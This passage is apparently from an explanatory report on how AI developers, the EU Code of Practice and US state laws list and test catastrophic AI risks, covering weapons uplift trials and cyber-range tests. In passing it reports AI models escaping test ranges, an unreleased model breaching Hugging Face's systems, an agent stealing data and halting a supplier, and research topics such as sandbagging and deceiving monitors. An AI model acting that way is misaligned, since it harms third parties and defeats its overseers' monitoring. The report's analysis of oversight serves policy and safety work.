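| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Thresholds include chemical and biological weapons, and AI research and development | Risk Reports covering all deployed models |
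| Frontier Model Forum | Survey of members' frameworks, 18 June 2025 | CBRN; advanced cyber threats; advanced autonomous behaviour | None |

OpenAI and Google use "tracked" differently. OpenAI's Tracked Categories are the domains it takes most seriously. Google's Tracked Capability Levels, new in version 3.1, sit below its Critical Capability Levels and cover significant risks that may appear before a model reaches those. A model can therefore be assessed in one of OpenAI's tracked categories without having shown the kind of capability needed to reach one of Google's tracked levels.

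The forum's consensus is also only partial. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of their frameworks include risks in "two or more" of the three domains, so a company could leave out cyberattack and still be part of the consensus.

Developers revise these lists often, so anyone copying from them should check the dates. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it three times by the end of May. The last revision adjusted the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat model better.

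OpenAI's list is the oldest of the three and is due for replacement. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached its upper, "Critical" level of capability. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that level for Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was under way.

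OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has sections on the same three categories. According to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Astra and Sol are both Critical in cybersecurity and High, the lower level, in biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High in self-improvement. OpenAI has a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. That list also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

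### Nuclear and radiological weapons

In 2025 OpenAI split its CBRN category, keeping biological and chemical capabilities on the main list and moving nuclear and radiological ones to the research list. OpenAI hasn't published its judgment on each criterion, but it gave enough reasons for an outsider to work through the criteria.

Nuclear weapons easily meet the severity criterion, since an explosion in a city would kill far more than the thousands of people in OpenAI's definition. The case is weaker for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority in its research for that reason. Nuclear weapons also meet the last criterion, because a detonation does its damage at once.

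Whether the outcome is net new depends on the actor. Several states had nuclear weapons long before language models existed, and basic information about weapon design is public. But a small group building a weapon undetected would be new. OpenAI's definition of the category reflects this by covering a model that could significantly speed up work towards a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected".

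Plausibility is more doubtful, because a model can explain physics but can't supply enriched uranium. OpenAI points to the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. A model could still help, for example, a group that already has material but lacks the expertise to use it. I would count this criterion as met, but by a smaller margin than in the biological case, where the materials are easier to get.

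Nuclear weapons development fails the remaining criterion, measurability. The knowledge needed to make a working weapon is classified, and OpenAI concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". Suppose a tester without clearance asks a model how to solve a problem in weapon design, and the model gives a confident, detailed answer. The tester can't check whether the answer is correct, so the test can't show whether the model has crossed a threshold.

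OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and tests whether they do. A refusal test measures a model's propensity to help rather than its capability, so if someone got round the refusals, OpenAI would know less about what they had gained than if they had asked about a pathogen. Under its framework, OpenAI plans to respond by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government, whose weapons scientists can judge the models' answers.

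Google kept nuclear and radiological threats in its misuse domain, while OpenAI's main list doesn't mention the word "nuclear". Including these threats doesn't mean that Google has solved the problem of secret answers.

### When a grave risk has no test

OpenAI gave two kinds of reason for moving nuclear capability off its main list. Physical barriers are a reason to think the risk is lower, but secrecy only makes the risk harder to assess. Once a domain leaves the list, a reader can't tell which kind of reason led to the move and will probably assume that the risk was small.

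There is still a decent argument for requiring a test. If nobody can tell whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met, the company either never acts or always has to act. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations", and it is reasonable to attach strict duties only to such areas.

Requiring good tests before tracking a domain tends to favour dangers that come from users over those that come from the model. Apart from nuclear and radiological weapons, everything on OpenAI's research list concerns what a model might do without direction or against its overseers. The list includes two kinds of autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing worse in a test than in real use), and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving a monitor or planting flaws in safety code. These are hard to measure partly because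 the model being tested may not cooperate.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the 2025 revision on broader grounds, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the whole point of such a framework is to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. That seems right to me as a description of what the research list is for. It is less clear that a company will put enough effort into the list, because a good test would turn a research topic into a binding commitment for the company that paid for the test.

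OpenAI's research list has some practical effect. Once a model reaches either threshold in any Tracked Category, long-range autonomy triggers a report on safeguards against misalignment, and a model found able or inclined to undermine its safeguards must have safeguards that work anyway. OpenAI has also reported on at least one research topic, sandbagging, alongside its main results in the GPT-5.2 system card. But only Tracked Categories have their own thresholds that can delay a release.

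A domain can also become hard to measure after a developer starts tracking it. Anthropic's policy required a written case on misalignment risks once a model crossed a certain threshold in AI research. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The domain was at least as dangerous as before, but the evidence had become worse. Under a strict reading of OpenAI's second criterion, such a domain would be a candidate for removal.

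Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying on its judgement about whether each model had crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. OpenAI has a comparable rule for sandbagging. If testers can't get round a model's sandbagging, they should assume a cautious upper bound on its true ability. Both measures make the developer responsible for dealing with the lack of a test, and both would also work for nuclear capability.

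The simplest remedy for someone drawing up a new list is to rate severity and measurability separately. Nuclear capability would get the highest rating for severity and a low one for measurability, with a note that the evidence needed to measure it is secret. A manager reading that entry would know to find a partner with clearance, which they wouldn't learn if the list left nuclear capability out.

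### Causes inside the capability lists

These lists sort risks by capability, but developers also have to consider the causes of a risk when they choose a safeguard. Google's framework starts with causes, separating misuse from machine-learning research and misalignment, and then lists CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation as domains of misuse. Google separates AI research from misuse because it thinks this research could worsen several kinds of risk, including misuse, misalignment and structural risks.

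The division changes what Google has to do. For misuse, Google requires safeguards on a dangerous model only when people outside the company can use it. For AI research and misalignment, the requirement extends to high-risk uses inside the company, since a misaligned model can cause harm without outside users. At the lower of its levels for misalignment, Google may also accept a model if it is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. Google makes no such allowance for misuse, where a bioterrorist could retrain a model that lacked those inclinations.

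Testing also differs by domain. Google calls for caution in reading the results of weapons tests because it expects that outsiders may try harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities. For AI research, it doesn't expect anyone to work harder than Google at using its models.

OpenAI first names the domains, then considers two possible causes of harm in each, a malicious user and a misaligned model. These call for different safeguards. To guard against a malicious user, OpenAI can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for abuse or restrict access to trusted users. These measures do little about a model acting on its own, so for that risk OpenAI relies on alignment, oversight of the model's actions and limits on what it can access. At the High level, biological and chemical capability requires safeguards against misuse, while cyber capability requires safeguards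 against both misuse and misalignment.

The two arrangements differ in how they classify a breach from the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach does not meet Google's definition of misuse, because no threat actor used the model to cause harm. Google's levels for AI research and misalignment cover stealth, situational awareness and research ability, but not hacking. Google's testers could combine the results from both categories, but neither category explicitly includes the combination. In OpenAI's framework, the breach fits under cybersecurity, with a misaligned model as the cause.

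Tracking the right domain didn't ensure that safeguards covered every use of a model. OpenAI's framework called for protection against misaligned models with High cyber capability in "large-scale internal deployment", which doesn't obviously include a test. In August the company wrote that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations in which models at or above a set capability level have tools.

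## How the EU Code of Practice and US law list risks

The EU AI Act requires companies that put the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models. The Act defines systemic risk but gives little guidance on how to identify it, so a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess.

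Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories gain legal certainty and face less paperwork than companies that prove their compliance in another way. CSET sees the Code as a sign of what the EU will expect from non-signatories too. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI voiced support for the Code, while Meta said it would not sign.

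The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting say in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed this would affect only about 5 to 15 companies.

### How a provider identifies risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a provider draws up its list of systemic risks in two parts. First, it starts from five broad types of harm and lists the risks that could come from its model, using incident reports, near misses, information on similar models and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office. It then examines what each risk is like and where it comes from, and decides which ones are systemic. Second, it adds the four specified risks, regardless of what it found in the first part.

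Measure 2.2 calls for scenarios showing how each risk on the combined list could arise. The provider then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the results with limits it set in advance.

The rules for those limits are stricter for the specified risks. The provider has to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. A provider can argue that a risk it found in its search isn't systemic, but it must treat cyber offence as systemic because that is a specified risk.

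### The four layers of Appendix 1

Appendix 1 of the Code contains the material for this procedure, in four layers.

| Layer | Contents | Sorts risks by | Use in the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Public health; safety; public security; fundamental rights; society as a whole | Harm | Starting the search |
| Nature | Three essential and six contributing characteristics | How the harm arises and spreads | Deciding whether a risk is systemic |
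| Sources | 14 capabilities; 10 propensities; 13 affordances and other conditions | Cause | Explaining how the harm could happen, and what to test |
| Specified risks | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Mostly capability | Making sure that no provider leaves these out |

The first layer is a deliberately broad harm taxonomy. Its examples include major accidents, privacy, concentration of power and animal welfare. Starting with broad categories makes a provider less likely to overlook a risk, although nobody can test a model for "risks to society as a whole". The novice's pathogen comes under public health and public security. A model that marks down one ethnic group when helping employers sort job applications comes under fundamental rights.

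Under the second layer, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The contributing characteristics strengthen the case but are not required. They include speed, irreversibility, a tendency to set off further harm, and the power of a few people to do disproportionate damage. A slow, reversible harm could therefore qualify as systemic under the Code, though it would fail the last of OpenAI's criteria.

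The third layer divides causes into capabilities, propensities and affordances. This works well for the agent that was told to steal a customer list and shut down a medical supplier, because an analyst can record offensive cyber skill and autonomy as capabilities, "lawlessness" as a propensity, and tool access and weak human oversight as affordances. Under the AI Risk Repository's rules, the entity in this case was only "other".

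Some of the 14 capabilities are odd entries, though. One, which the drafters added late, is the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". It is worded as an ability but describes a harm, so a tester would have to decide which ability leads to the infringement before building a test.

The Code lists its specified risks last. CBRN and cyber offence both cover models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the damage they could do. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, either across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. These three risks concern what a model enables somebody to do, whereas loss of control means that the people in charge of a model can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. OpenAI has a separate category for AI research, but the Code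 includes it only as one of the ways in which people might lose control.

### How discrimination left the main list

The four specified risks remain from a longer list. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, and the list became shorter in each of the next two drafts.

| Version | Main list | Position of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
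| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; discrimination | Main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight | Main list, excluding intentional misuse |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | List of other risks "for potential consideration" |
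| Final version, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Example of a risk to fundamental rights, for use in the provider's search |

In December, the drafters moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight, and it stayed there when they restored that category's old name. They also removed discrimination from the main list.

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the entry on discrimination covered illegal treatment of large numbers of people, for example when organisations use a model to automate high-stakes decisions. It was the only entry that the drafters defined entirely by a model's propensities. They said they chose the main list partly on practical grounds, such as whether a provider could assess a risk and whether anyone had shown how. They also considered whether each risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination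 was included under these criteria, so its later removal wasn't due to a lack of ways to measure it.

The AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, added a note to that draft suggesting that the list might ultimately belong in official guidelines. Its reason was that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code.

By the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination joined privacy, child sexual abuse material and many others on a secondary list. A provider had to select a risk from that list only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters called the risks they had removed serious, but wrote that other rules dealt with them better,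 including the AI Act's rules on AI systems and EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the Council, soon objected. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* told the responsible Commissioner that making such assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, objected that the draft turned an investigation of risks into an optional selection by the companies. Outside assessors would then look only at what a company had selected. The letter also complained that the draft had downgraded sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but those had never been on the main list. The second draft had also put them on a secondary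 list, though it required signatories to consider them.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* objected to the main list as well, as the company had since the first draft.

Suppose a company builds a recruitment product on a biased general-purpose model. The EU AI Act counts recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company has to manage risks to fundamental rights. But *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group CDT, points out that this duty covers only risks the company can reasonably reduce through product design or by providing technical information. Redesigning the product probably won't change the underlying model.

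The platform law wouldn't help much either, because its risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The digital markets law applies only to companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Regulators decide case by case whether data protection law applies to the model. The drafters were right that other laws cover discrimination in general, but those laws put little direct pressure on the company that trained the model.

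### The legal test: "specific to the high-impact capabilities"

The drafters' main reason was Article 3(65) of the Act, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

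On the drafters' reading, a risk to fundamental rights qualifies only if it comes from what the most advanced models can do. Marking down job applicants from one ethnic group doesn't qualify, because a much weaker model can do that too.

Benifei and colleagues reply that the drafters confused two questions. The first is which models belong in the systemic-risk class, which the Act decides by capabilities or reach. The second is what the provider of such a model must assess, and they argue that this includes every systemic risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, with no further condition. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* makes the related point that harm can result simply from large numbers of people adopting a model.

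The drafters have the better reading of the article, because the negotiators' letter quotes the part of the definition about effects but omits the opening words about capabilities. The negotiators do have better evidence of what they meant to pass, since Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. However, a preamble can help a court interpret an article but can't override the article's words.

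Discrimination might qualify even on the narrow reading. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If prejudice grows with capability, some discrimination may be partly a product of scale. However, the final Code lists "specific to high-impact capabilities" as an essential characteristic and "increases with model capabilities" as only a contributing one, so the first must require more than the second. Manipulation is also doubtful by that standard, because weak models can write propaganda too. The drafters kept manipulation, and the line between it and discrimination seems to depend on judgement as much as on the text.

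The definition also sets a standard for high-impact capabilities that rises as the most advanced models improve. Once ordinary models can guide a novice through making a pathogen, that ability will no longer be specific to the most advanced ones, although the danger will be greater. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. The Code avoids it only for the four specified risks, which providers must assess in any case.

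In the final version, the drafters gave the critics part of what they wanted. They made the five types of harm the compulsory starting point for the search for risks, and included non-discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse material among the examples that providers "will draw upon". But they didn't put discrimination back on the main list, and they kept the capability test as an essential characteristic. In their closing statement, they also urged the Commission to say that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

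The Code is less selective about which harms providers must report than about which risks they must assess. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and the breach counts as a serious incident, the provider must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. A provider could therefore have to report discrimination even if it had decided not to assess that risk.

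### Harm levels and named routes in US law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The definition combines a level of harm with a list of routes to it. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these:

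- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law covers a risk only if the harm is large enough and comes about through one of the listed routes. It therefore doesn't cover a model whose wrong medical advice kills 60 people, because that isn't a listed route, or a chatbot that ignores an instruction to stop without causing that much harm.

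The novice's pathogen clearly fits if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The agent that stopped a medical supplier's shipments for a week probably doesn't, because the harm was too small. Discrimination doesn't fit, because none of the listed routes covers it and it usually builds up over thousands of separate decisions.

The wording of a risk list can determine which cyberattacks it covers. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid that causes $2 billion in damage. The Code's entry on cyber offence covers this, because the model enabled a large-scale attack. California's cyberattack provision apparently doesn't, because people supervised the model throughout. A company that copied its cyber entry from the California law would miss much of the misuse that most developers worry about.

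The law also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act has the same structure. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either CBRN weapons or a model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the figure of 100 may not apply to the final version.

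There is nothing comparable at the federal level yet. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments, and Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet known whether the standards will name capability domains.

### OpenAI's legal list and its own list

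OpenAI now keeps separate lists of risks for legal compliance and for its own purposes. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements, including California's act and the EU Code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

| Danger | EU Code | California | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
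|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Specified risk | Named route | Tracked | Listed, with tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Specified risk | Named route | Research only | Listed, but no tier describes them |
| Cyberattack | Specified risk | Named route, if unsupervised | Tracked | Listed, with tiers |
| Loss of control | Specified risk | Named route | Research only, for autonomy and undermining safeguards | Listed, with mostly exploratory tiers |
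| AI self-improvement | Possible origin of loss of control | Not named | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Specified risk | Not named | Not tracked | Listed, without tiers |

The legal framework has a much lower harm threshold than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so a cyberattack that cost $60 billion and killed nobody would count under it but not under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal definition mentions only "fatalities", although California also counts serious injuries.

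OpenAI takes its headings from the EU's Code and some of the content under them from California law. Under loss of control, it includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. That wording isn't in the Code. OpenAI put it there because loss of control was the closest of the EU's four headings, but the conduct doesn't always involve a loss of control. For example, a criminal could tell an agent to extort money and leave it to work unsupervised, and the agent would be doing what its user wanted.

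Listing a risk under a legal heading hasn't always led to a way of measuring it. OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological weapons in the CBRN category, but its upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and the lowest describes general help with research. It has no tiers for manipulation because it considers monitoring after release better than testing before it. The Code lets a provider replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four it specifies, and manipulation is one of the four, so it is hard to see how the lack of tiers meets Measure 4.1. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects it to change.

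The legal framework lists only the four risks that the Code specifies. It doesn't state whether OpenAI considered discrimination or privacy in its own search, or why these risks didn't qualify. The fuller documents sent to the AI Office may explain this, but the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outsider can't tell from the public document whether a company searched and found nothing or hardly searched.

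## Setting thresholds and running tests for weapons and cyber capability

For each domain on its list, a developer sets a capability threshold, which is a written description of the level of ability that would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. The developer promises to add those safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold. Testing whether a model has reached it is hard because the threshold concerns what people could do in the world with the model's help, while most tests measure how the model performs on computer-based exams.

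### From a threat model to a decision

OpenAI lays out the whole procedure in its 2025 framework. The developer starts from the threat model and looks for the bottleneck. In the earlier example of a novice with a known pathogen, the bottleneck is working out what to do when a laboratory step fails.

The next step is to write the threshold. OpenAI's lower level in biology, High, applies to a model that gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI counts only help that these people couldn't have got from the tools available in 2021.

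Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached that level without helping someone make a weapon. The developer therefore needs a proxy that is safe to measure and tends to rise with the danger. OpenAI mostly uses automated tests, including some on laboratory troubleshooting, and runs them on every model the framework covers. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the level.

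That score should leave a safety margin. Suppose virologists think a model could coach the novice once it gets about 80 of 100 troubleshooting questions right. A developer that set its threshold at 80 would probably react too late, because users may get more out of the model than the testers did, and an improved version may follow within weeks. If better prompting has added ten points in the past and an update another ten, the threshold should be about 60. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, each of which leads to slow and expensive further testing.

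OpenAI's staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert testers. The group also considers how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The last step is the safeguard, which depends on the level.

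| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself using tools and equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Without human help, finds and exploits flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
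| What OpenAI requires | Security controls during development, and sufficient safeguards before release | Sufficient safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what would be sufficient |

The High and Critical levels in biology concern different people, so a model that excelled at original research but taught beginners badly could reach Critical before High. A developer that tested only for help to novices would miss this.

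Google's Critical Capability Levels are closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical threshold, because they mark the minimum ability that could lead to severe harm. Google's lower Tracked Capability Levels resemble an early warning, but they describe a smaller danger rather than adding a safety margin, which would be a lower score for the same danger.

### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

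Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. To measure it, researchers recruit people like those in the threat model, randomly assign them to work with or without the AI model, give everyone the same tasks and compare how many succeed. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick the AI model, and researchers couldn't separate its effect from the effect of motivation.

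Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial of mid-2025 models in which hardly anyone completed the core laboratory steps. It is the largest public trial of its kind, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions with no human guidance. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

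The success rate for novices was 4/77 (5.2%) with a model and 5/76 (6.6%) without one, a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. Nine successes in all are too few to show whether the model helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with a model that cuts the chance of success by three quarters or one that multiplies it by more than two and a half. For the difference, a standard approximation gives a range from about 9 points lower with the model to 6 points higher.

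The researchers had expected more successes. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes per failure). Its finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that there was no uplift.

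The partial results, though, mildly suggest that models helped. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a ratio of 1.25 that just missed statistical significance. Model users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So models in mid-2025 probably helped a little, and an effect much above the top of that range is unlikely. There is no agreed figure for "meaningful" assistance in OpenAI's sense, so it is unclear whether 1.4 times qualifies.

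The trial also differs from OpenAI's threshold in ways that made the work easier in some respects and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than it would be for someone working alone. But OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background in a relevant field, while about half of the participants came from outside biology. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to the model. A determined person might have got more out of the same models, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

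Novices gain far more from models on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, which appears to be an odds ratio, since the ratio of the two percentages is nearer 3.5. The effect is solid either way, as its interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is well above 1. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 28% with a model and 5% without.

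A developer that had only the computer-based result would think the novice was much more capable than the laboratory results suggest. In the laboratory, models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants couldn't always tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

Developers' own laboratory trials add little evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* lists a 2025 Anthropic trial among the earlier hands-on studies, which were rare and either short or very small, with ten or fewer people. Anthropic has since supported what it calls an extensive laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous.

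Such trials also fall behind new model releases. Two new models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial, and the second reached participants four days before the end. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, when better models were already available. By November, OpenAI was rating new models High in biology and chemistry, but the largest public trial still covered only models available in the summer of 2025.

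### OpenAI's first Critical rating

In cybersecurity, testers can let the model attack a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and watch whether it breaks in. This is harmless only if the range is sealed off. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four developers reached real systems during tests that summer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has built several ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to get through. In AISI's tests, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

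In February, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, now called GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI took 25 days to move from that finding to the stronger one that Astra had reached the Critical level.

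On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination (the model may have seen some of the answers in training), so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

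That last result is the most relevant because the Critical level concerns hardened systems, and the benchmark scores establish little about those. But OpenAI doesn't make clear in its announcement how much the experts guided the model, which matters because both versions of the Critical threshold apply to a model working largely on its own.

OpenAI's framework called for the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI took the narrower step of pausing only the internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools and started monitoring all its work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company as slowing development until it had the right safeguards.

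By 18 August many of Astra's workloads were still on hold, as was the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The new monitoring was using about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it later linked this pause to the Hugging Face breach. After the two weeks, it continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large run that it had paused, but it was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September, when it announced that Astra was Critical.

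Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. If "cannot rule out" triggered it, OpenAI should have stopped all development on 7 August, unless its new security requirements already counted as specified safeguards. If the duty began only with the formal rating, it never had any effect, because OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. A developer writing a rule like this should name the finding that triggers it. "Cannot rule out" is the safer choice, since a company controls how long it takes to reach a formal rating.

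Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested whether it could be tricked into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI also added filters outside the model and planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first.

### Outside tests on hardened targets

The security company Irregular also tested the model, with more mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on tasks involving real software and hardware rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra at the Easy level, from 15% to 30% at Medium, and from 17% to 39% at Hard. Neither model solved any Elite tasks. This is a big improvement within a few months, but from Irregular's figures alone, it would have been hard to justify concluding that Astra had reached a threshold that requires attacks on "many hardened real-world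 critical systems".

AISI's next result made the rating easier to defend. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on its hardest range, a simulated company doing sensitive research. Builders of most ranges plant weaknesses for the model to find, but they planted none in this one, and experts had reviewed the network's design. GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra took control in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

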